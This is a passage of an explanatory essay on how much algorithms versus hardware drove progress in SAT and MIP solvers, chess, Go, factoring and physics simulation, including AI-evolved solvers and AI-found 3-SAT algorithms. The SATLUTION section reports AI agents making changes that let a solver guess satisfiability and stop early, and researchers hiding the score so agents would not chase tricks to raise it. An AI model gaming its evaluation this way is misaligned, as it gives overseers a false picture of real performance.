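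SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that satsuma-iter+kissat won the main track in 2026 by solving 276 problems, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. Each competition uses a different set of problems, so a lower count than in earlier years does not mean that solvers got worse. Satsuma is a tool for breaking symmetries. If ten people must share nine chairs, for example, swapping any two people leaves the problem unchanged, so a solver without such a tool may rule out the same arrangement many times with different people in the chairs. Symmetry breaking adds clauses that allow only one version of each arrangement.

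The 2026 results also show how little extra hardware can add to the range of solvable problems:

| Track | Cores | Time limit | Problems solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 s | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 s | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 s | 301 |

The cloud winner could use 32 times as much processor time per problem as the main-track winner, and it solved 9% more problems. Mallob, which won the parallel and cloud tracks, also used Satsuma, so software could explain part of even this difference. The tracks also used different processors. The extra cores mostly made solving faster, since the cloud winner needed at most 200 seconds for any problem it solved. Koch and colleagues likewise found that more computing time rarely made an unsolvable MIP problem solvable.

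### Solvers improved by AI

Language models now help improve SAT solvers. In early experiments, they changed only small parts of an existing program. *AutoSAT*, for example, lets a language model rewrite a solver's heuristics, the rules it uses to choose what to try next. The resulting solvers beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems and the much stronger Kissat on 4.

AE-Kissat-MAB, the 2025 winner, also came from this approach. Its developers used language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude, to propose changes, and selected among them with an evolutionary process. *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues) describes the method as a replacement for manual tuning.

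*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system built by a team mostly from NVIDIA that gave AI agents control over whole solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. It began with five solvers from the 2024 competition and went through 70 cycles. In each cycle, one agent planned changes and another wrote the code. The system then tested the new solver, first on 115 easy formulas and then on a larger set of past competition problems with known answers. It checked every satisfying assignment by substitution and every claim of unsatisfiability with a separate proof checker. Solvers that passed ran on all 400 problems from the 2024 competition, and the agents used the results to plan the next cycle.

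The SATLUTION solvers were tested on the 2025 competition problems, which the agents had not seen. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems. On the same computers, the gold medallist, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 and the official runner-up 331. (Both did slightly better than in the competition because the hardware was different.) The 13-problem lead is large compared with the three-problem gap between the gold medallist and runner-up, but it is only about 3% of the problems, and a count of solved problems does not give a speedup. Yu and colleagues call the 2025 winners "human-designed", but AE-Kissat-MAB was itself a product of language models, so the result does not cleanly compare AI with human developers.

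Besides starting the process, the researchers wrote the initial rules, the evaluation program and the correctness checks. When the agents worked without those rules for 20 cycles, 7 cycles failed and 8 produced much slower solvers. Some of the agents' changes made a solver guess that a formula was satisfiable and stop early. The researchers also withheld the PAR2 score for the first 33 cycles so that the agents would improve the solver in general instead of finding tricks to raise the score.

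Each full evaluation took about an hour on 800 processor nodes. If all 70 cycles had included one, the total would have been about 56,000 node-hours. In a two-by-two table, the improvement counts as entirely algorithmic because the new solver runs on the same computer as its competitors, but the agents needed a lot of hardware to find it this way.

In 2026 the SAT Competition created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers and excluded them from the regular prizes, according to its *Competition Tracks*. 机器之心's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026) reports that an AI-tuned solver had to outperform the best solver made without AI to win an award. A team led by Huawei won such an award for satisfiable formulas in the parallel track.

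### One solver for each kind of problem

In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had an AI agent write a new solver for each kind of problem. They divided a large archive of competition problems into 189 families, each with a common origin. The agent could see 80% of each family's problems while it wrote and tested the solver, and the researchers kept the other 20% for validation. On average, a solver took an hour and a half to write and cost $37, or about $7,000 for all 189.

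Many of these specialist solvers do not use clause learning. For instance, one family of formulas requires placing more rooks on a chessboard than its rows can hold. A conventional solver works only with the clauses and may have to examine an enormous number of placements, while the specialist solver detects the chessboard structure and counts the rows to show that no placement works.

Green and colleagues compared each specialist with whichever of four former competition winners was best on that family. The specialists were 12 times faster on average, or 5 times faster if the time to check their answers is included. The speedup shrinks because a specialist can finish so quickly that checking its proof takes longer than finding it. General-purpose solvers would need more than seven years to become 5 times faster if they improved at the 23% a year in Grace's analysis.

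But the comparison favors the specialists, because a general-purpose solver has to handle formulas of any kind, while a specialist needs to work on only one family and may fail on everything else. Even so, the specialists were slower than the best former winner on 36% of families. The averages use PAR2 scores, so they depend partly on the penalty for timeouts. The factor of 5 reflects the value of specialization as well as the agent's skill, since human experts could presumably have written fast solvers for some of these families if paid to.

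A better test of general progress is whether specialists help on problems outside the families they were written for. Green and colleagues combined more than a hundred early specialists into one general-purpose solver, which they say won "the SAT track" at the 2026 competition. This was probably an award for AI-generated solvers on satisfiable formulas, since such solvers could not win regular prizes and satsuma-iter+kissat won the main track. In recent years at least three quarters of the competition's problems have usually been new, so the combined solver is unlikely to have won just by recognizing formulas from the archive. It is still unknown how much of its advantage would remain on kinds of problems that none of its specialists were written for.

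## What do chess, factoring and physics simulation add?

Chess, factoring and physics simulation broadly support the solver results, in which algorithms contributed about as much as hardware, but the evidence is weaker. They also show how much the split between hardware and algorithms depends on what we measure. In chess, the split changes when we measure progress in rating points instead of computing power. In factoring, the speedup from algorithms grows with the size of the number being factored.

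### A survey of six fields

The widest comparison is Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which also supplied the SAT competition rates. Grace wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to help predict what would happen once AI systems could improve their own software. The speed of that process would depend partly on how quickly algorithms can improve, so Grace looked at how quickly people had improved them so far. The main finding is that gains from algorithms were "roughly fifty to one hundred percent as large" as gains from hardware. On a log scale, algorithms therefore account for between a third and a half of the progress.

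The evidence behind this range is uneven:

| Field | Progress | How Grace separated out hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | about 23% faster a year | programs ran on the same or similar computers |
| Chess | about 50 rating points a year | rough estimates of what faster processors add |
| Go | about one handicap stone a year | rough estimates, as programs ran on different computers |
| Factoring | about 5.5 more digits a year | not possible |
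| Physics simulation | varies by application | a chart from another report, with little explanation |
| Mixed-integer programming | speed doubled each year | Bixby's runs on identical computers |
| Machine learning | accuracy rose by ever smaller amounts | mostly not attempted |

Chess and Go count as one field. Where no fixed-hardware test existed, Grace subtracted an estimate of hardware's contribution from the total progress, so any error in that estimate carries over to the algorithmic part. The MIP rate is Bixby's chained figure, which attributes a much larger gain to algorithms than to hardware. Grace describes the paper as "a collection of first glances", so the range of 50% to 100% is best read as preliminary.

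### Chess ratings and computing power

Chess has better data than most fields, because programs have played each other for decades. Their strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference D between two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 100 points higher should score 64%, and one rated 400 points higher should score 91%. Only rating differences matter, so ratings can be compared only among players linked by games. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), a study of chess programs written by AI, warns that a rating of 1800 in one pool is not the same as 1800 in another.

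A faster computer helps a chess program look further ahead. The number of positions to examine grows exponentially with the number of moves, so each extra move of depth requires the computer to be several times faster. According to Grace, David Levy and Monroe Newborn put this factor at about six. In the 1970s Ken Thompson had versions of his program Belle play each other at different depths, and found that each extra move added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000. A factor of six is 2.6 doublings, so each doubling of speed was worth

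200 / 2.6 ≈ 77 points

This is why people often treat a doubling as worth a fixed number of points. But Thompson already saw the gains shrink above 2000, and modern programs play far above that level. The LessWrong user hippke measured the effect in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* by repeatedly halving the computing power of Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, and playing each version against the next. These are some of the results:

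| Positions searched per move | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million → 8.7 million | 14 |
| 2.2 million → 1.1 million | 35 |
| 137,000 → 68,000 | 175 |
| 8,500 → 4,300 | 335 |

The individual figures are noisy, but the trend is clear. A program that already plays nearly perfectly gains little from searching more moves ahead.

Grace estimated that hardware produced about half of the progress in computer chess. The best program on a Swedish rating list gained about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007, and a common rule of thumb gave 60 points for each doubling of processor speed. If speed doubled every two years, hardware contributed 30 of the 50 points a year. A hardware change in 2008 suggests a much smaller contribution. The Swedish testers moved to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times the cores and a 64-bit operating system, and ratings rose by an average of 120 points.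 After subtracting the likely effects of the cores and the operating system, Grace attributed 0 to 30 points to the doubled speed, which would be at most 15 points a year at the same rate of doubling.

The effects of hardware and software are also easy to confuse in that list. Almost all of its progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump, when the testers introduced the new computer and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, at the same time.

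### Old chess programs on new computers

In July 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a cleaner experiment, which he described in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* It consists of two matches:

- The old program runs on a typical computer of its time, and the experimenter finds how little computing power the new program needs to match it.
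- The new program runs on a typical computer of its time, and the experimenter finds how much computing power the old program needs to match it.

Suppose the new program can match the old program's play with only 1% of the old computer's power, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new computer's power to match the new program's play. The new program is then 100 times more efficient at the old level of play and 10,000 times more efficient at the new level. The additional factor of 100 appears only at the new level because the new program's developers designed it for bigger computers. The two-by-two table of running times shows the same kind of interaction.

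hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, carried out part of this plan with Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the new one. Good desktop processors had become about 8 times faster over the same period, so

log share of algorithms = log 32 / log (32 × 8) = 63%

In a separate run, Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with about a twenty-seventh of the computing power. That run had only ten games, too few to show whether adaptation to bigger computers made a difference.

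hippke gives a different split, with 30% to 50% for hardware. Running Stockfish 3 on 8 times the computing power gained it 189 points. This is half of the 379 points between the two versions on an independent rating list, and 30% of the 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions of the same program play each other and the gaps come out larger. However, both gaps compare the versions on equivalent hardware, so they measure software alone. The gain from hardware should be added to them. With the smaller gap, the total is 379 + 189 = 568 points, and algorithms account for 67% of it. With the larger gap, they account for 77%.

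Ratings are also an unreliable way to estimate how much more efficient a program has become. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which studies how research effort turns into progress, converts a gain of ΔE points for Stockfish into an efficiency factor using

factor = exp(ΔE / 143)

which is a doubling for every 99 points. For Stockfish 3 and 13, this formula gives a factor of 14 with the independent list and 83 with the team's own tests. The factor that hippke measured directly, 32, lies between them.

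Some of the software gain also depended on computing power used before the match. In 2020 Stockfish began to judge positions with a small neural network, a method that *PAWN* (2026) traces to computer shogi. Developers train such a network in advance on a very large number of positions. Unlike Stockfish 3, Stockfish 13 has such a network, so the factor of 32 includes the benefit of the training but not the computing power it required. Christiano had asked experimenters to leave out features that an old computer could not have produced, or at least to measure their effect.

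A test over a longer period shows how much the result depends on the unit. hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong program from the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13 on the same modern processor. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which puts it 941 rating points behind. Stockfish 13 was rated 3630, so Rebel would be rated 2689 on the modern computer. It had been rated 2415 on a 1990s Pentium, so the faster computer added 274 of the 1,215 points between the two programs' original ratings. Measured in rating points, algorithms account for the other 77% of the progress.

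Computing power gives a more even split. Stockfish 13 could match Rebel while searching 20,000 positions per move to Rebel's 16 million, a factor of 800. The modern processor was about 200 times faster than the Pentium, by hippke's estimate, so algorithms account for

log 800 / log (800 × 200) = 56%

Algorithms look more important when measured in rating points because Rebel gained so few points from a faster computer. The old and new ratings also come from different pools of players, so the 274 points are uncertain. The factor of 800 doesn't have this problem because it comes from direct games between the two programs.

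A new program on an old computer also plays well. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8 on a 1997 home computer would have played about as well as Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. Home computers running the programs of their own time reached that level only around 2006.

### Go

The evidence for Go is weaker than for chess. Grace found that programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades, and that doubling the computing power added roughly 100 rating points in the middle of the range, enough to beat an otherwise identical program about 65% of the time. Grace concluded that hardware could account for around half of the progress. But many of the ratings came from a server where developers could use any computer and often chose more powerful ones for important tournaments.

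Neural networks have since made the split harder to define. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points out that KataGo, a modern Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search, a level older programs could not reach even on large clusters. This looks like an enormous gain from algorithms in a test on fixed hardware, but the commenter argues that it comes mostly from hardware, because the search methods are old and the change was that developers could afford to train large networks.

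### Why another study credits computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the chess experiments. They find that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement in five fields:

| Field | Observations | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 88% |
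| Go | 104 | 49% |
| Weather forecasting | 18 to 22 | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 85% |

They plotted each system's performance against the logarithm of its computing power, rather than running old programs on new computers. They then fitted a straight line and calculated how much of the variation it explains. In chess, the line rises by 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 points per doubling. They attributed the remaining variation, 12% in chess, to everything else, including algorithms.

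This method attributes to computing power the effects of anything that improved alongside it. Suppose that each year computers double in speed, which adds 60 points, and better programs add another 60. After ten years, computers have doubled in speed ten times and the best program is 1,200 points stronger. The results lie exactly on a line that rises by 120 points per doubling, so computing power statistically explains 100% of the variation, even though half of the progress came from better programs.

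The same problem affects the real data. Weather forecasts improved as computers grew, but satellites and forecasting models got better over the same decades. Two of the five protein-folding systems are AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which differ in design as well as in computing power. For chess, the researchers measured computing power in positions searched per second. More efficient code also raises that number, and in the solver experiments such a gain would count as algorithmic progress.

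The percentages can also be too low. Go ranks convert only roughly into Elo points, and any conversion error counts as variation that computing power does not explain. The percentages depend on the rating scale too, which a true division of credit would not. When Thompson and colleagues use the logarithm of the rating instead of the rating, the explained share rises from 49% to 63% for Go and falls from 88% to 80% for chess.

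Thompson and colleagues have good reasons to attribute much of the improvement to computing power. Engineers in these fields have shown in experiments that more computing gives better results, and organizations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on that basis. But this evidence does not show how much of the progress would have happened without better algorithms. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Their percentages are therefore compatible with the experiments in which algorithms contributed half or more.

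### Factoring

Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on this being hard for numbers with hundreds of digits. Grace found that the largest number factored had grown from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, but could not say how much of this was due to algorithms. People were also using about 10,000 times more computer time on each new record than in 1990.

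A comparison of two algorithms on numbers of the same size avoids this difficulty. The quadratic sieve was the leading method for large numbers in the 1980s, and the number field sieve replaced it in the 1990s. Both look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number N. Take N = 1,411. The quadratic sieve squares numbers slightly above √N, subtracts N and keeps the results that have only small prime factors:

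40² − 1,411 = 189 = 3³ × 7

44² − 1,411 = 525 = 3 × 5² × 7

Neither result is a square, but their product is 315², so (40 × 44)² − 315² is a multiple of 1,411. This difference equals (1,760 − 315) × (1,760 + 315), or 1,445 × 2,075. The largest common factor of 1,445 and 1,411 is 17, which gives 1,411 = 17 × 83.

For large N, most of the work lies in finding enough results with only small prime factors. Such results become rarer as the numbers get bigger. The number field sieve does part of its arithmetic in an extended number system, where the numbers it has to factor are much smaller when N is large. Without their lower-order terms, the standard formulas for the running times are:

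quadratic sieve: exp[(ln N)^(1/2) × (ln ln N)^(1/2)]

number field sieve: exp[1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

For a 512-bit number, which has about 155 digits, ln N is 355 and ln ln N is 5.87. The exponents are then 45.65 for the quadratic sieve and 44.31 for the number field sieve, so the newer method is about exp(1.34), or 4, times cheaper. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. The last column shows algorithms' share of the progress if computers had also become 1,000 times faster:

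| Size of N | Algorithmic factor | Log share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 384 bits | 0.7 | none |
| 512 bits | 3.8 | 16% |
| 768 bits | 120 | 41% |
| 896 bits | 640 | 48% |
| 1,024 bits | 3,400 | 54% |

The same pair of algorithms can therefore give almost any split between hardware and software gains, depending on the size of the problem. At 384 bits, for example, the newer algorithm is slower. MIP and SAT solvers also gained most on hard problems, but for factoring this effect follows from the formulas and does not depend on the choice of test problems.

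The factors are approximate, because the formulas leave out terms that can be large. The formula for the number field sieve predicts fairly well how the work grows with the size of the number. It implies that RSA-250, a challenge number with 829 bits, should take 2.7 times as much work as the 795-bit RSA-240. The same team factored both, and *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, lists roughly 2,700 core-years for RSA-250 and 900 for RSA-240, a factor of 3. (A core-year is one processor core running for a year.) But the missing terms partly cancel when we compare two sizes with one algorithm, which need not happen when we compare two algorithms. It would be more reliable to run both methods on the same modern hardware, which researchers could now do because Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* runs the quadratic sieve entirely on GPUs.

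The current factoring record is RSA-896, a 270-digit (896-bit) number. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring it on 19 September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to *Is RSA broken?*, the job took about 30 GPU-years, using up to 2,048 GPUs over ten days. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that the GPUs would otherwise have been idle. The previous record, RSA-260, took 13.5 GPU-years, which its solver, Eric Lu, valued at about $400,000. At the same price, RSA-896 would have cost about $900,000.

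These records did not need a new algorithm. By the formula, RSA-896 requires 6.7 times as much work as RSA-250, or about 18,000 core-years on the processors that the earlier team used. It took 30 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of about 600 cores. The GPUs were useful only because Lu and Weis had versions of the number field sieve that ran on them. We could therefore attribute the gain to either hardware or algorithms, as with the parallel barrier solver of the 1990s.

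The algorithms are still improving too. In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys, according to Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026). But progress in theory does not always bring a speedup. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports that AI-generated papers from Google Research proved the number field sieve's running time without unproven assumptions, which confirms how fast the existing method is but does not make it faster.

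### Physics simulation

The physics examples come from *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, a 2004 report by David Keyes and others, which Grace summarizes. One is a chart of progress in simulating magnetic fusion, in which magnetic fields confine hot gas. It expresses software improvements as the increase in computer speed that would have had the same effect. By this measure, software and hardware contributed about equally. The chart comes with little explanation, so it is hard to check.

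The other example concerns spin models, which represent a magnetic material as a grid of tiny magnets, each influenced by its neighbours. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped up these simulations by three orders of magnitude and better algorithms by another seven. Together, they made the simulations 10 billion times faster, and algorithms account for 70% of this on a log scale. The yearly gains were 32% from hardware and 91% from algorithms.

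A speedup of 10 million from algorithms is plausible for this problem. The traditional method changes one magnet at a time. Near the temperature at which the material loses its magnetism, large groups of magnets point the same way, and reversing a group takes a huge number of single changes. Cluster algorithms, which physicists developed in the late 1980s, reverse whole groups at once. The number of passes over the grid needed to reach an independent arrangement grows roughly with the square of the grid's width under the traditional method, but hardly grows with cluster algorithms. Doubling the width therefore almost quadruples the advantage of cluster algorithms, so the speedup from algorithms depends on problem size here too.

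Both examples probably overstate typical progress. Grace notes that the 2004 report seems intended to win support for scientific simulation, which gave its contributors a reason to choose cases with impressive gains. The spin-model figures also cover only one class of models, over a period that includes a major breakthrough. They are good evidence that algorithms can contribute far more than hardware, but not of how often this happens.

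## Are solvers typical of algorithms in general?

Solvers are probably not typical. Most algorithms have improved less than LP, MIP and SAT solvers did in their best periods, and nearly half of the algorithms in a broad survey of textbooks have barely improved. But the survey compares worst-case running times, which have changed little for solvers even as they have become much faster on real problems.

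### Why the measured fields may be unusual

To measure algorithmic progress, someone has to keep an old program, get it running on a new computer and find suitable test problems. People are more likely to go to this trouble in a field they already believe has improved, and companies are more likely to publish results that make their products look good.

This can greatly distort estimates of the typical speedup. Suppose that algorithms became 1,000 times faster in five fields and no faster in five others. If researchers study only the five that improved, they will report a typical speedup of 1,000, while the geometric mean over all ten fields is 32. Measuring the same five fields more carefully would not correct the error. The PCAST claim about progress "in many areas" has this weakness, since it was based on a single LP model.

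### A survey of 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, chose problems regardless of how much progress had been made on them. They looked at the courses taught at 20 leading universities and picked 11 areas of computer science, such as cryptography, databases and robotics. For each area, they took one textbook from each decade since the 1960s where one existed. These 57 textbooks gave them 113 algorithm families, each consisting of the algorithms that solve one problem. They traced improvements in each family through more than 1,137 research papers.

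They judged an algorithm by its worst-case running time, the largest number of steps it can need on a problem of size n. They kept only the fastest-growing part of the formula, so 0.5(n² + n) steps counted as n². A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered this growth rate. The average family contains eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements on the original.

For hardware, they used SPECInt, a standard set of programs for testing processor speed. An earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson puts the hardware gain since 1978 at a factor of 50,000. Over the 39 years to 2017, when their data end, that is about 32% a year. The last column below uses this rate to calculate a log share for the median family:

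| Problem size n | Families that outpaced hardware | Median yearly gain from algorithms | Log share of algorithms, median family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 34% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 47% |

The median algorithm improved faster than hardware only for problems larger than about a trillion.

Nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item closest to a given one, shows why size matters so much. The obvious method checks all n items. A better method that rules out half of the remaining items at each step needs only about log₂ n steps, so the speedup is n / log₂ n:

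n = 1 thousand: 1,000 / 10 = 100

n = 1 million: 1,000,000 / 20 = 50,000

n = 1 billion: 1,000,000,000 / 30 ≈ 33 million

With a thousand items, the better algorithm gives a far smaller speedup than the 50,000-fold gain from hardware. With a million items the two gains are equal, and with a billion the gain from the algorithm is hundreds of times larger. In factoring, the gain from better algorithms also grew with the size of the problem.

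### Families that improved greatly and families that did not

The median does not show two large groups of families. In 14% of families, algorithms improved by more than 1,000% a year. In most of these, the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one took polynomial time. One example is finding the optimal binary search tree, which arranges a list of keys so that the average look-up is as fast as possible. Thirty keys can form about 3.8 quadrillion different trees, too many to try one by one in practice. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method that needs about n² steps for n keys, or 900 for thirty keys.

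Such enormous speedups depend on a weak starting point. Many algorithm families begin with brute force, which nobody could have used on a large problem. But Bixby's speedups start from CPLEX 1.0, a commercial product that people used.

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. Sherry and Thompson suggest several possible reasons: researchers may have given a problem little attention, its algorithms may already be optimal, or it may still be intractable at the sizes studied.

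Sorting by comparison leaves little room for improvement. A thousand items can be in 1,000! different orders, and each comparison has two possible outcomes, so no method can guarantee a sorted list with fewer than log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,530 comparisons. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, needs at most 8,977. No other comparison method can reduce that maximum by more than 5%.

Progress also tends to come in bursts. One textbook problem is to find the stretch of adjacent entries with the largest sum in a list of n numbers. The best algorithm took n³ steps in 1977 and n steps by 1982. Progress stopped there because any method has to read all n numbers. In the survey as a whole, 34% of the known families improved in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. Some algorithms had reached their limits by then, and the remaining improvements may have been harder to find. Researchers may also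 have moved to approximate methods, which the survey leaves out.

### Do the formulas hide larger constants?

Dropping constants from the formulas could exaggerate progress. Suppose an old algorithm takes n² steps and a new one takes 1,000n. For a problem of size one million, the new one is a thousand times faster, but it looks a million times faster if the 1,000 is dropped. This is a serious problem in matrix multiplication. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors have excellent worst-case formulas, but their constants are so large that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever implemented these algorithms.

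To see how common this is, they worked out the number of steps with constants included, mostly from the algorithm outlines in the original papers. They could do this for both the first and last algorithms in 65% of families, and the speedups were nearly the same as before. Where an algorithm went from exponential to polynomial time, the constant shrank by 28% on average.

This is good evidence for the families that could be checked. The conclusion is more doubtful for the other 35%, because complicated algorithms are harder to analyse and probably more likely to have large constants. Step counts also exclude the time a processor spends waiting for data from memory, which can be considerable on large problems.

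### Why solvers would score badly

The survey covers only exact algorithms, and it excludes several kinds of improvement that matter to solvers: spreading the same work over more processors, using less memory, and running faster on most inputs without improving the worst case.

Sherry and Thompson also treat a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement. Their reason is that when n is a billion, going from 2^(2n) steps to 2^n is an enormous speedup but still leaves far more steps than any computer could run. However, real MIPs are often much easier than the worst case. MIP solvers became 50 times faster between about 2001 and 2020, which counts as no progress under this rule because their worst case remained exponential.

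LP would also look very different. Khachiyan's 1979 algorithm would count as the great advance even though it is impractical, and dual simplex with steepest-edge pricing would not register as progress at all.

SAT is the clearest test because both its theory and its practical solvers have a long record. Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2^n steps, and theorists look for algorithms that need at most 2^(cn) steps for a smaller c. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, gives the 1985 result for 3-SAT in the table below. The results for 1999 and 2002 come from a comparison by Paturi, Pudlak and colleagues (2005), and the last from Gaspers (2019), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a set of lecture slides:

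| 3-SAT algorithm | c | Steps for 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every assignment | 1 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer, 1985 | 0.694 | 7.9 × 10^20 |
| Schöning, 1999 | 0.415 | 3.1 × 10^12 |
| Hofmeister and others, 2002 | 0.410 | 2.2 × 10^12 |
| Best without random choices, 2019 | 0.409 | 2.1 × 10^12 |

The 1999 and 2002 algorithms make random choices, so the 2019 result is a bigger achievement than the small change in c suggests. Still, these bounds hardly changed after 1999. For formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment, Paturi and colleagues proved a bound with c = 0.386, but even this would reduce the last number in the table by only a factor of five.

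Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, note that every known approach to SAT saved less over exhaustive search as clauses got longer. For SAT with clauses of any length, Gaspers reports that after more than 50 years of research nobody had found an algorithm that takes as few as 1.9999^n steps.

Over the same period, practical solvers improved enormously, as the time leap test showed. A worst-case bound has to hold for every formula, including those of no practical interest. Formulas from chip and software checking have regularities that clause learning and preprocessing can exploit, so a solver can get much faster on them without a better worst-case bound.

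### The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no 3-SAT algorithm can have a c below some fixed positive number. OpenAI's algorithm and a similar one that Anthropic's AI found independently refute it, because their c shrinks towards zero as the formula grows. They take 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) is any quantity that becomes a negligible fraction of n as n grows.

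According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms decide whether a formula is satisfiable and also count its satisfying assignments.

In worst-case theory this is a far greater advance than anything in the table, but it has not made practical solving faster. Both companies' papers state that their algorithms are not meant to be run, as Majdoddin (2026) notes in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The running time shows why. Apart from a constant factor, the new value of c is

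c = log log n / √(log n)

which falls extremely slowly. Even with a constant of 1 and logarithms in base 2, c is 0.90 for a formula with a billion variables, more than twice the 0.41 of earlier algorithms. It would drop below 0.41 only at about 2^470 variables. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms.

The slow decline is due to how Anthropic's algorithm works. It translates the formula into a network of K linked tables and combines them in a series of levels. Each additional level squares K but divides the exponent by only about 1.4. Making the exponent 100 times smaller therefore requires making log K 10,000 times larger.

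The real constants are much larger than 1. Majdoddin calculated that Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier ones only when a formula has at least about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. Improvements to the algorithm lowered this estimate to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a broad class with the same structure can beat the earlier ones below about 2^6000 variables. Better engineering therefore won't make this approach practical, though a different structure might.

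Even the theoretical consequences are limited. Many proofs that other problems are hard had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these results survive, with very slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms do not contradict. Lance Fortnow adds on the blog Computational Complexity that the algorithms do not help with problems such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating such a problem into 3-SAT creates so many extra variables that the gain disappears.

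AI systems have also found improvements that are small even on paper. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) describes an algorithm by Anthropic that decides whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. It takes about n^1.9992 steps instead of n². For a billion numbers, the speedup is

(10^9)^0.0008 ≈ 1.017

or less than 2%, even if the constant did not increase. The result is important because theorists had widely believed that no exponent below 2 was possible. It would also count as an improvement under the survey's definition, so a count of improvements reveals little about how much faster programs have become.

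### How to read the solver results

Selection probably makes the best-known solver results look more typical of algorithms than they are. Algorithms for PCAST's production-planning model sped up by about 104% a year over 15 years, and Bixby's average for LP between 1988 and 2004 was 66% a year. The median algorithm family in the survey improved by only 28% a year, even at a problem size of one billion.

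More recent solver results are much less unusual. Algorithms improved by 12% a year for LP and 22% for MIP between about 2001 and 2020, and by about 23% a year for SAT between 2007 and 2011. The survey's median was 15% a year at a problem size of one million and 28% at one billion. The comparison is rough because the solver figures come from measured running times and the survey's come from worst-case formulas.

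The result also depends on the hardware baseline. Koch and colleagues estimated that after 2001 computers sped up LP and MIP solving by only 16% a year, half the long-run SPECInt rate. Against that baseline, the median family at a problem size of one million would have nearly kept pace with hardware, and between 30% and 50% of families would have outpaced it.

A typical family may also be the wrong comparison for a field that attracts a lot of money and talent. The median includes problems that few people worked on and problems like sorting, where almost nothing was left to gain. If we exclude the families that barely improved, about a third of the rest outpaced hardware at a problem size of one thousand, more than half at one million and about 80% at one billion. These figures are too optimistic as a forecast, since nobody knows in advance which families will improve. A heavily funded field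 with room for improvement probably falls between these figures and those for all families.

The link between funding and progress is loose. Bixby failed to get funding for LP research just before the field's best years. Companies later invested heavily in solvers, partly because the solvers were already improving, so high funding can result from progress as well as cause it. Worst-case 3-SAT had decades of attention from leading theorists, but its bounds hardly improved between 1999 and 2019.

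## Do better algorithms depend on better hardware?

Some algorithms became useful only when computers had more memory or more processors. The clearest recent case is LP on graphics processors. But the largest jump in MIP software came from ideas that already worked on 1980s computers, and MIP algorithms kept improving after gains in the speed of individual processors had slowed.

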